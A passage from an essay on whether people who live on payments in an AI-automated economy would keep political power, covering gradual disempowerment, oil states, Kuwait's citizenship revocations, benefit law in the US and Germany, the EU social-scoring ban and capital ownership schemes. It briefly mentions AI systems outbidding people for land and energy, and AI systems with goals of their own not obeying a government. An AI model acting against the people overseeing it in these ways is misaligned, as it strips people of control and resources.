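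*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require anyone to want more power. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human labour and judgement. If AI replaced that labour and judgement, people's votes and purchases would have less influence too. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI would have less reason to keep its citizens productive, and less to lose by reducing their rights.

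A government could also replace human police and soldiers with machines. Security forces come from the population and sometimes refuse to act against it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about half of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. One reason was that large peaceful movements persuaded soldiers and police to change sides. Protesters could not win over an automated force in the same way, though whoever controlled it might still hesitate to use it.

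Kulveit and colleagues expect a basic income to solve only part of the problem. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy and the state, like the citizens who get 2.5% of a very large output. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford even basic goods.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so in them society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any resistance. He expects people to organise against AI before it makes them powerless. Dorrell gives two early examples of such organising. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment.

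Both groups won while their employers still needed them. Resistance would probably achieve most early on, when citizens could use the bargaining power in the first row of the table to secure the entitlement in the third row. A strike would hardly matter once the payer could produce 95 units alone. A general boycott would hardly matter either, because owners whose taxes funded everyone's income would keep the goods that nobody bought. A boycott of one company could still work, since its customers would go to its competitors.

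### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. Under a common definition, the money must also come from abroad, go directly to the government, and take only a few people to produce. If governments become less responsive when they don't need taxpayers, these countries should be less democratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether reliance on oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared fuel exports, as a share of the economy, with a democracy score from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait would score about one and a half points lower than a similar country without fuel exports. He suggested three explanations: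 a government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, it can spend more on its security forces, and the economy can grow without producing the educated, specialised workers who tend to demand a say in government.

The result depended on the method. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect in a fixed-effects test, which compares each country with itself over time and so removes the influence of lasting features such as its colonial history. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2009) built datasets reaching back much further and also followed countries over time. It found that growing reliance on resources did not undermine democracy.

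*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that foreign companies had kept.

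Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the link between oil wealth and authoritarian rule is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico did so around 2000. Smith and Waldner also see survivorship bias in the small Gulf monarchies. Some of them might never have become independent without oil, so there are few poor equivalents to compare them with. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no general resource curse.

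The evidence therefore better supports a narrower claim, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable (Ross 2013, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*). In a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine themselves cite, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI has similar effects, a dictatorship that no longer needs workers may last longer, while an established democracy has a good chance of surviving.

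Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who feared a revolt built welfare states to prevent one, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI, which could detect a revolt early and use autonomous drones to defeat it.

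AI may not resemble oil closely enough for any of this to apply. Goldstein and Salib point out that rentier state theory concerns money from abroad that the government collects directly. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would have to tax them and would still need their cooperation. Andersen and Ross's history supports this distinction, since oil seems to have protected autocrats only after governments took over the profits. But if only a few thousand people owned the AI, they would hold the bargaining power, and Marta would not be one of them. In other respects the comparison may be too optimistic, because oil states still need human soldiers, officials and workers.

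### Kuwait's withdrawn citizenships

Kuwait comes closer than most countries to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' work. Oil revenue funds the state, foreigners do most private-sector jobs, and only about 1.5 million of the 4.5 million residents are citizens. According to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025), citizenship brings health care, education, public-sector jobs, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations.

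Kuwait's government began withdrawing citizenship on a large scale in March 2024. Two months later the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that 71,059 people, or 4.6% of all citizens, had lost their citizenship by 15 April 2026. A Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000, including relatives whose status depended on theirs. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that another 415 people, including a billionaire, lost their citizenship in October. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports 33 more in early December.

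Officials say they are correcting fraud and unauthorised dual nationality, but New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had obtained citizenship legally. They include about 30,000 women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men, many of whom had given up another nationality to do so. The law also allows the state to withdraw citizenship in its "supreme interests". The Gulf Centre for Human Rights concluded that the campaign did not respect international standards (Stockwood, 2026, *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*).

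People who lose Kuwaiti citizenship formally lose their right to state benefits, although The National (2025) reports that women naturalised through marriage could keep some services for a time while they appealed. IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* cites human rights groups that documented frozen bank accounts and refusals of schooling and health care. The government could do this by changing who counted as a citizen, without changing the benefit rules, so the lack of behavioural conditions did not protect people who lost citizenship.

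In some cases the threat did concern conduct. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri* quotes a source close to the family as saying that the interior minister threatened five times to revoke the citizenship of the activist's father unless he silenced his son. The family then lost its citizenship. Middle East Eye describes a woman who said in an online discussion that she would get her citizenship back "through the law". The authorities accused her of insulting the state, cut off her phone line and state health care, and deported her to Egypt without her children.

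Most of the people affected were not activists. Kuwait shows how easily a government that doesn't need its people's work can exclude some of them. Most Kuwaitis still have their benefits, so the case doesn't show that such a government stops supporting people. The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'* reports that Kuwaitis welcomed the campaign at first, when the government presented it as a crackdown on fraudsters living off the country's generous benefits. The mood changed as more families lost someone's citizenship.

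### Votes without work

The most obvious objection to this argument is that democracies reliably pay pensioners, even though they can't strike and few employers need them. Since 2011 Britain has normally raised its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. In the terms of the bargaining model, votes have given pensioners something close to an irrevocable entitlement.

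However, today's pensioners also have allies who work, because younger voters expect to retire one day and don't want to support their parents in the meantime. And votes protect a pension only if the government can find the money. After 2010, Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly because foreign lenders demanded it. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, but with the banks closed and no other source of money, the government accepted similar terms about a week later. A country whose citizens lived on the profits of foreign AI companies could be in the same position.

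Norway is the usual example of a democracy that became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. They credit its institutions, quoting the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and critical newspapers when it found oil. But Norway has always needed its workers. If oil provides about 30% of state revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people with jobs. Norway is therefore good evidence that resource money doesn't ruin a strong democracy, but much weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

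*Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, offers the fullest reply to the pessimists. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters do not want to starve, so nearly everyone would demand redistribution if AI displaced most workers. They also draw on a theory that a dictator can stay in power by rewarding a few generals, while an elected leader needs support from about half the voters and can win it most cheaply by providing things that benefit everyone. If a single company owned all the AI, its owners would have very few votes, so politicians could tax it heavily without losing an election.

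They are less sure than Drago and Laine that revolt would become impossible. New technology could make dangerous weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to threaten a government, and AI systems with goals of their own might not obey it. That would preserve citizens' bargaining power, but in a way few people would welcome.

Goldstein and Salib explain well why an elected government would keep paying. Their argument is weaker on what happens if a government stops holding honest elections, because workers' bargaining power has helped to defend democracy as well as to win it. In March 1920, right-wing soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Millions of workers went on strike, officials refused to follow orders, the central bank would not release money, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI ran the ministries, the central bank and the power stations, the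 leaders of a similar coup would need control of the software, but not the cooperation of workers and officials.

The greater danger to citizens' incomes in an established democracy is a sudden break with democracy, such as a cancelled election or a coup. People without work would then have few means of forcing the government to restore what they had lost. It seems unlikely that an established democracy would gradually leave its citizens without an income.

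### A payment that someone could stop

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to worry even if the payments never stop. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. He gives the example of a slave with a kindly master. The master may let the slave do as he likes for his whole life, but he could change his mind at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit argues that people can therefore be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, contrary to a common view of freedom.

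Suppose Marta gets $1,500 a month with no conditions, but the minister can stop anyone's payment without giving a reason. He is a decent man and has never done it. Marta may still decide not to sign a petition against him, and she may laugh at his jokes if they meet, because she has no other income and he could stop her payment despite his good character. On the common view she is free, because nobody has interfered with her.

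For Pettit, a rule that interferes with Marta's life doesn't dominate her if the people subject to it control it, for example through elections, public rules and the right to challenge a decision. Suppose parliament required her to do 20 hours of activity a week, under a clear law that she could help to change and an independent court would apply. She might find the rule pointless, and it would take up much of her week, but no official could use it to make her keep quiet. On Pettit's view, she could be less dominated under that law than with an unconditional payment that depends on the minister's goodwill.

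Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the common view can account for the case of the kindly master. They argue that the slave is less free in proportion to the chance that the master will interfere, so if that chance is close to zero, little is wrong. That seems right for a single choice in a single month. But over forty years of payments, Marta would live under many ministers, and she could not know in advance what all of them would be like.

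Another objection is that nobody can remove the power completely. A majority can change almost any law, even a constitution, so the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people always remain exposed to what enough others might do together. But Marta is far more exposed if one official can stop her payment this afternoon than if only two successive parliaments could abolish it. The more people who would have to agree to end the payment, and the longer it would take, the less reason she has to please any of them.

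The formula for what one person would accept can also measure this kind of dependence. *T* − *F* is the most that someone with unchecked control over Marta's payment could make her give up, and it is the same whether the minister is generous or cruel.

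## Which legal and administrative rules limit conditions?

The minister in the last example has power over Marta because the law treats her payment as his to give. In *The New Property*, Reich (1964) argued that the law should treat such payments as the recipient's own. He had noticed that more and more Americans depended on what he called government largess: pensions, welfare, public jobs, contracts and licences. Judges often regarded these as gifts and reasoned that if the government was free to give nothing, it was free to attach any condition to what it gave.

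Reich compared this to feudalism, in which a tenant held land only as long as he did his duty to his lord. By contrast, Marta doesn't have to justify how she uses a house she owns, and an official who wants to interfere has to show that he is allowed to. Reich wanted the same burden of proof to apply to benefits that people live on. The government could still fine or otherwise punish someone who broke a rule, but it would take away their income only as a last resort. Every condition would have to be relevant to the purpose of the benefit.

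Reich ended with Alexander Hamilton's line that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Hamilton was writing about judges, and the US constitution still forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's salary while the judge is in office. Reich wanted similar security for everyone else. He also knew that automation might make the problem bigger. In a footnote, he mentioned a committee that had just called for a guaranteed income for every American, whether or not they worked, because computers were replacing labour.

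### How far American courts went

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. The recipient must get notice of the reasons, and she must be able to question witnesses against her and speak to the person who decides. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. The majority cited Reich and reasoned that someone wrongly cut off could have nothing to live on while she fought the decision. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, recalls learning as a student that the Court had turned aspects of Reich's insights into law.

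Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court limited that ruling by allowing the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how many mistakes an extra procedure would prevent, and what it would cost. The majority thought that a disabled worker could usually turn to welfare in the meantime. According to the dissent, George Eldridge had lost his home and furniture, and his family was sleeping in one bed.

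Under this test, the value of a hearing depends heavily on what else a person has to live on. Suppose a hearing costs $400 and lowers the chance of a wrongful stop from 10% to 4%. If a wrongful stop does $1,000 of harm to someone with savings, the hearing prevents $60 of harm on average and isn't worth its cost. If a wrongful stop gets Marta evicted and does $20,000 of harm, the hearing prevents $1,200 of harm on average. The legal case for a prior hearing would therefore be stronger in a post-labour economy, where most people would have no other income or savings.

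A hearing can correct a mistake about the rules, but it can't stop a legislature from changing them. When Congress replaced the main cash welfare programme in 1996, it specified that no individual was entitled to the new assistance. The legal scholar David Super argues in *A New New Property* that procedural rights have done little for poor people, as Reich himself predicted, and that repeated cuts have left them with less to protect.

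In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could end a pension that the recipient had paid into. Ephram Nestor came to the United States in 1913, and he and his employers paid into Social Security from 1936 to 1955. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation and ended pensions for people deported on that ground. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his payments. The majority held that he had no property right in future benefits, because Congress needed flexibility to adjust the system, and that the Court would step in only if a change had no rational justification at all.

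The majority had a point about flexibility, since a government that could never change promised payments could not correct a badly designed scheme or share out losses in a crisis. But that is a reason to let Congress change pensions for everyone, and Nestor lost his because of his politics. Reich thought the decision summed up the feudal view of benefits. The decision still stands, so an American who lived on a federal AI dividend could not rely on having paid in, or on having received it for decades, to protect the payments.

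### Benefits and constitutional rights

American law gives more protection when a condition interferes with another constitutional right. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), South Carolina refused unemployment benefit to a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturdays, her Sabbath. The Supreme Court ruled for her. It compared the refusal to a fine for worshipping on Saturday, and said it made no difference whether the benefit was a right or a privilege. The ruling is an example of the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, under which a government may not use a benefit to obtain what it could not demand by law.

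Courts have used the doctrine to block some conditions. In 2011 Florida began requiring everyone who applied for cash welfare to take a drug test, and fewer than 3% of applicants tested positive. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2014 because the tests were searches and the state had no reason to suspect the applicants of drug use.

However, judges have often found that a condition does not infringe any right. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed New York to end a mother's welfare because she refused to let a caseworker into her home. In 1988 it upheld a law that stopped households from qualifying for food stamps because a member had gone on strike, reasoning that the government did not have to subsidise strikes. Under these precedents, an American government could not make Marta's payment depend on her vote or her religion, but it might well be able to require her to let inspectors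 into her home. It could probably also require 20 hours of volunteering, since the constitution contains no right to free time.

### Germany's right to a minimum

Germany's constitution protects human dignity and defines the country as a social state. The Federal Constitutional Court derives a right to the minimum a person needs for a decent life from these two principles. People don't have to earn this right by supporting themselves. The constitution also forbids amendments that would abandon either principle, so a hostile majority in parliament could not easily remove the right.

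In 2019 the court decided how far this right allows sanctions. The job centre had cut the benefit of a trained warehouse clerk by 30% after he told an employer that he would rather work in sales. When he then failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job, it cut the benefit by 60%. After another failure within a year, he could have lost the whole benefit, including rent and health insurance contributions.

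In *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), the Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to require claimants to help themselves, mainly by seeking work, and to enforce this with sanctions. But it held that each sanction must be suitable for getting people to cooperate, necessary because nothing milder would work as well, and reasonable given the burden on claimants. It also held that the longer a rule has been in force, the better the evidence for it must be, and the less parliament may rely on "mere assumptions" (English text).

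The court upheld a 30% cut because parliament could plausibly assume that it worked. It struck down cuts of 60% and 100% because nobody had good evidence that they brought people into work or that milder sanctions would not. The court also objected to cutting benefits in cases of extreme hardship, and to making every sanction last three months even if the claimant had started to cooperate. The state may stop the whole benefit only if, and for as long as, someone refuses a real job that would support her straight away.

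This reasoning would rule out most sanctions if there were no jobs. The court accepts a duty to cooperate only if it helps people overcome their need. Applying for jobs that don't exist wouldn't do that, and neither would volunteering for 20 hours a week. The exception for refusing a job would never apply. A German government that wanted an activity requirement would have to find another justification or apply the requirement only to money above the minimum. The amount protected is less certain, because parliament has some freedom in setting the minimum.

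### The 2026 reform

On 1 July 2026 Germany replaced its basic income support for jobseekers with a stricter scheme. The table compares the sanctions, as the labour ministry (BMAS) describes them in its *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2026). The percentages refer to the standard rate, which covers living costs but not housing.

| What the claimant does | Sanction before July 2026 | Sanction since July 2026 |
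|---|---|---|
| Fails to apply for jobs or refuses a course | 10%, 20%, then 30%, for one, two and three months | 30% for three months |
| Misses an appointment | 10% for one month | Nothing the first time, then 30% for one month |
| Misses three appointments in a row | No special rule | Loses the standard rate, then the entire benefit |
| Refuses an actual job offer | Up to 100% for two months, but only after an earlier breach | 100% for one to two months, from the first refusal |

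The rule on three missed appointments avoids the 30% limit by treating the absences as a question of entitlement. The law presumes that a claimant who misses three in a row cannot be reached, and being reachable is a condition of entitlement. Her standard rate stops first, while payments for housing costs continue for another month. If she comes to the job centre in person during that month, she gets the standard rate back with a 30% cut; otherwise she loses the whole benefit. Officials should first offer her a conversation, and they must make exceptions for hardship and for good reasons such as illness.

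This claimant gets her money back by turning up, so the rule is in effect a behavioural condition, even though a government has some reason to stop paying a person who may have moved away or died. *Ciao, Bürgergeld!* (2026), by the campaign group Sanktionsfrei, calls the presumption a fiction that gets around the 2019 ruling. It adds that many people who miss appointments have depression or anxiety and can no longer open their post.

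The rule on refused jobs looks vulnerable for a different reason. The court allowed a total cut only as long as the job was available. But according to the *Einlegeblatt zum Merkblatt*, a leaflet from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), the cut lasts at least a month even if the job has gone or the claimant has since accepted it. The law professor Kiessling (2026) notes that a 100% cut is not automatically unconstitutional, so the dispute is about the details. The employer-funded lobby group INSM goes further in *Leistungsreduzierung Bürgergeld* (2026), maintaining that the sanctions are constitutional and could be harsher.

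Parliament passed the reform in March 2026 without waiting for the evaluation of the previous law, which the research institute IAB had said would be ready only in December. Five months after the new rules began, the employment agency still had no data on whether they worked, according to the news report *Nahles* (2026). The government can cite research finding that sanctions speed up job entry, but this research does not establish that a total cut works better than a 30% cut.

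Opponents announced legal action as soon as the reform took effect. The Left party said in July that it was considering a constitutional case, as *Linke prüft Verfassungsklage gegen neue Grundsicherung* (2026) reports. It would need allies, because only the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of parliament can ask the constitutional court to review a law directly, and the party has about a tenth of the seats. Sanktionsfrei plans to support claimants until one of their cases reaches the court, which can take years. A lower court referred the warehouse clerk's case in 2016, and the ruling came in November 2019.

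Lower courts have already acted on another part of the reform, a cap on housing costs during a claimant's first year. In one case, a job centre had cut a household's housing money by €669.50 a month. Anhalt (2026), in *Sozialgerichte stoppen erste Jobcenter-Bescheide zum neuen Grundsicherungsgeld*, reports that judges stopped some job centre decisions applying the cap, but not all. Brock (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, reports that the social court in Kassel blocked a cap in November because the job centre had not worked out the local rent limit properly. These were urgent proceedings, which can protect a tenant before courts settle the larger constitutional questions.

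### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring by governments and companies since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

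Marta's city would probably be breaking the law if it lowered her housing benefit because a model had marked her down for unpaid parking fines and late library books, since that data comes from unrelated contexts. A benefit agency would probably also be breaking the law if its model scored her reliability and stopped all her money over one late form. The data would come from the same context, but the treatment would be out of proportion to what she did.

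The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. Under the guidelines, a welfare agency may not use AI to estimate the risk of fraud from facts with no clear connection to it, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, but it may look for fraud with relevant data it has collected lawfully. The Commission also objects to a labour agency scoring unemployed people partly on unrelated matters, such as marital status, when deciding who gets support. The guidelines don't bind judges, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means.

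Ordinary benefit sanctions mostly fall outside the ban. A job centre that cuts a payment after a missed appointment uses a fact from the same context, under a published rule, and usually without a score. The Act also allows lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. Programs that only follow rules written by people fall outside the Act altogether, because its definition of AI does not cover them. That definition would probably exclude both Robodebt's averaging and a points scheme that officials ran with a spreadsheet.

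AI systems that help decide who gets, keeps or loses public benefits are classed separately as "high-risk" and must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies that break the ban on scoring risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, so they may face the smallest penalties even though they have the most power over citizens.

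### Eight administrative safeguards

Much of a recipient's security depends on routine choices about how an agency pays people.

Paying everyone removes officials' power to choose who qualifies and gives much of the electorate a reason to resist cuts. In 2024 the British government limited a winter heating payment to the poorest pensioners, so about 10 million others lost it. After an outcry, it extended the payment to about nine million pensioners in 2025. Groups that vote less might not get cuts reversed. A government can also redefine "everyone", as Kuwait's did when it withdrew people's citizenship.

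If the agency pays each adult separately, a husband or parent can't control the whole household's money so easily, and the state can't punish a family for one member's conduct. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that when Britain moved its main child payment from fathers to mothers in the late 1970s, families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. But a violent partner can still take the money after it arrives, and people who live together still share losses. IAB (2026) reports that German women whose partners had been sanctioned took up work sooner, perhaps to replace the lost income.

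Automatic enrolment prevents a payer from keeping people out with paperwork, although an automatic register can also remove people as easily as it adds them. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but didn't receive them. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and 18% of those who also got help with the application. Renewal has to be automatic too. After American states resumed regular checks on Medicaid in 2023, more than 25 million people lost cover, about seven in ten of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form.

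A rule that payments continue during an appeal prevents the payer from forcing people to drop their appeals by cutting off their income. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing $1,500 a month, each case takes two months, and 300 of them win. If payments stop in the meantime, those 300 go without $900,000 they were owed, and repaying them later won't undo an eviction. If payments continue, the other 700 receive $2.1 million they weren't owed, which the payer can recover from each person at $100 a month over two and a half years. Americans who appeal in time can usually keep their food stamps until the hearing or the end of the period already approved. In Germany an objection to a benefit cut doesn't normally suspend it, so claimants need urgent court orders. Continued payment can also deter appeals, because people who are unsure of winning may be afraid of having to pay the money back.

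Limits on sharing benefit records with other agencies help keep a payment system from being used to find or punish people. Courts can enforce these limits, as in 2020, when a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from many agencies to look for fraud, because it violated the right to private life. But governments often loosen the limits later. In June 2025 US officials gave immigration authorities data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid. A judge first blocked the use of the data, then allowed part of it. Germany's 2026 reform requires job centres to report suspected undeclared work to customs investigators, where they previously had more discretion, according to BMAS. A flat payment to all adults requires less personal data than a means-tested one, so there is less to share.

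If people can spend their money anywhere and withdraw it as cash, the payer can't decide what they buy, and they can support a protest without leaving a record. Münkler, Skobowsky and Spantig (2026), in *Scham und Beschämung als Herausforderung sozialer Sicherungssysteme*, warn that payment cards and benefits in kind may undermine the independence that welfare is meant to secure if they shame recipients. There is little direct evidence that cash protects political freedom, but its absence could be dangerous. In February 2022 Canada's government had banks freeze about 280 accounts linked to a lorry drivers' protest, without a court order. Cash already withdrawn would have stayed usable. It would help less in a country where shops no longer accept it, and a payer can still stop the next transfer.

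An independent paying agency makes it harder for a minister to stop one person's payment with a phone call. In Mexico, Progresa's national agency protected recipients from mayors and governors in this way. But legal independence can be fragile. The US Social Security Administration has been an independent agency since 1995, and the president could supposedly dismiss its head only for good cause. President Biden dismissed its head in 2021 after government lawyers concluded that this protection was invalid. In April 2025, under President Trump, the agency put more than 6,000 living immigrants on its list of dead people, so they could no longer use their Social Security numbers for work or banking.

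Finally, a formula can fix the amount, so that politicians can't raise it as a bribe or cut it as a threat. Before 1975, Social Security pensions rose only when Congress voted to raise them. In October 1972, a month before a presidential election, pensioners received a 20% increase with a notice that mentioned President Nixon's signature. Since 1975, increases have followed prices automatically. But if a formula is set by ordinary law, another ordinary law can override it, and Alaska's courts have let politicians pay less than the state's dividend formula provides.

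The choice of formula would matter even more in a fast-growing automated economy. A fixed $1,500 loses almost half its value in 20 years at 3% inflation. Linking it to prices would preserve its value, but recipients would still lose influence as their share of output shrank. If price-linked payments began at 30% of output and real output grew by 20% a year, they would be under 5% of output after ten years, assuming the same number of recipients. Linking payments to output would hold the share steady, but payments would then fall in a recession.

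### If the government ignores the courts

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work and can police them with machines could, in an extreme case, ignore all these rules. In 2016, Poland's government refused to publish several rulings of the country's constitutional court, and it later filled the court with its allies. A benefits law would not protect Marta if a regime controlled both the judges and the payment software.

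Many serious abuses, though, happen under governments that still obey judges. Robodebt ended after the government's own lawyer advised against it, and the Dutch all-or-nothing demands ended after the highest administrative court reversed its position. In both countries, a clearer rule or an earlier case could have spared many families.

Courts can also keep payments going when an administration fails. In 2017 South Africa's social security agency was about to lose its only way to pay more than 17 million grants, because its contract with a private company was invalid and it had not prepared a replacement. The Constitutional Court ordered the company to continue paying the grants for a year and banned it from using recipients' data for anything else. The court later made the responsible minister pay part of the legal costs personally.

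Food stamps in the United States need regular approval from Congress, and benefits for about 42 million people lapsed in November 2025 during the government shutdown. Federal judges ordered the government to pay, but it appealed, and the Supreme Court put the order for full payment on hold. The shutdown ended before the courts had settled the matter. Social Security pensions continued throughout because a permanent law authorises them. Recipients are safer when payments continue by default, because a government that wants to stop them then has to act.

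Such an act is easier to resist if everyone recognises it as a breach. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution works partly by helping citizens to coordinate. People who dislike a ruler's behaviour may stay quiet because they don't know whether others think it has gone too far. A clear limit gives them a shared signal. "Every adult receives the same amount on the first of the month" is a clear limit because anyone can see when the money hasn't come. "Adequate support for those who cooperate" isn't, since the government can always claim that Marta didn't cooperate. Publishing the number of stopped payments, with reasons but without names, would reveal abuses that affect only a few people.

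Rules can also force a government to involve more people. Suppose the agency, a judge and a parliamentary committee must all approve before anyone's payment stops, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. If one party appoints all three and they always decide alike, the chance is 10%. If software took over the approvals, that could remove this protection too.

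A law could also penalise breaches by requiring the state to pay double for every month of support it wrongly withheld, and by making ministers personally liable, as the South African minister was for legal costs. Such penalties deter a government that expects to lose power one day and face an honest court, but they have little effect on one that expects to stay in power permanently.

Delay may be the most useful protection a legal rule can provide, because it lets people act while they still have an income and a vote. Two months' notice gives a recipient time to find a lawyer, put some cash aside and tell a newspaper. Requiring two successive parliaments to approve any cut to the basic amount would put an election between the proposal and the cut, though this would not help if the government also cancelled the election.

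## Does owning capital protect people better than receiving payments?

A government that pays people an income can change the rules of the payment. Some economists and AI companies therefore suggest giving people capital instead, meaning the machines, data centres and company shares that would earn most of the income in an automated economy.

Owning an asset can include three separate rights: to receive its income, to sell it, and to decide or vote on how it is used. Someone who owns a flat outright can collect the rent, sell it and decide who lives there. Schemes that promise citizens a share in AI often include only the right to income.

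Each right would protect Marta differently. Income would pay her rent, and a right to sell would let her raise a large sum quickly, perhaps to hire a lawyer or leave the country. A vote would give her hardly any say over a company unless millions of other small shareholders voted the same way.

### Payments, funds and individual shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A tax-funded UBI gives little, because citizens can only elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public wealth fund gives more, because the state can also vote as a shareholder and keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own assets themselves, such as shares in an index fund, and the income doesn't pass through the state.

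| Scheme | Can people sell? | Who votes as shareholder | Who can stop the money, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded UBI | No | Private owners | Parliament, by cutting the payment; the paying agency, by taking someone off its list |
| Public wealth fund with a dividend | No | The state or its fund managers | Parliament, by spending the returns on something else; the paying agency, as with a UBI |
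| Individual shares, free to sell | Yes | Each holder, if the shares carry votes | The company, by keeping its profits; the custodian, by freezing the account; the state, by taxing or seizing the shares |
| Individual shares with limits on sale | Only as the rules allow | Each holder or a trustee | The same three, and the holder may be unable to sell first |

Trammell and Ho think any public fund gives citizens more control than a UBI. That may be true of citizens as a group, but it doesn't help one person in a dispute with the government. If the same agency pays both, Marta can lose a fund's dividend as easily as a benefit. Trammell and Ho also point out that a democratic fund that voted its shares aggressively might influence companies more than scattered shareholders could. So the scheme that gives the public the most power over companies may not make Marta the most independent of the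 state.

Owning shares does not guarantee an income, because the company decides whether to pay dividends. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, and its parent company, Alphabet, paid its first cash dividend in 2024. Shareholders did very well, but until then they could only get money from their shares by selling them. Someone with no other income who was not allowed to sell would have had nothing to live on for twenty years.

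### Alaska's dividend

For more than forty years, Alaska has run a public fund that pays a dividend. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Politicians can't spend this capital without another amendment. The investment returns are much less protected, because they go into the general budget unless a law provides otherwise.

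The first dividend law, in 1980, gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newer residents unequally, and in 1982 the state paid every eligible resident $1,000 instead. Under the formula used after that, the state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, 21% of the five-year total of $25 billion would be $5.25 billion. Half of that, shared among 625,000 people, would be $4,200 each.

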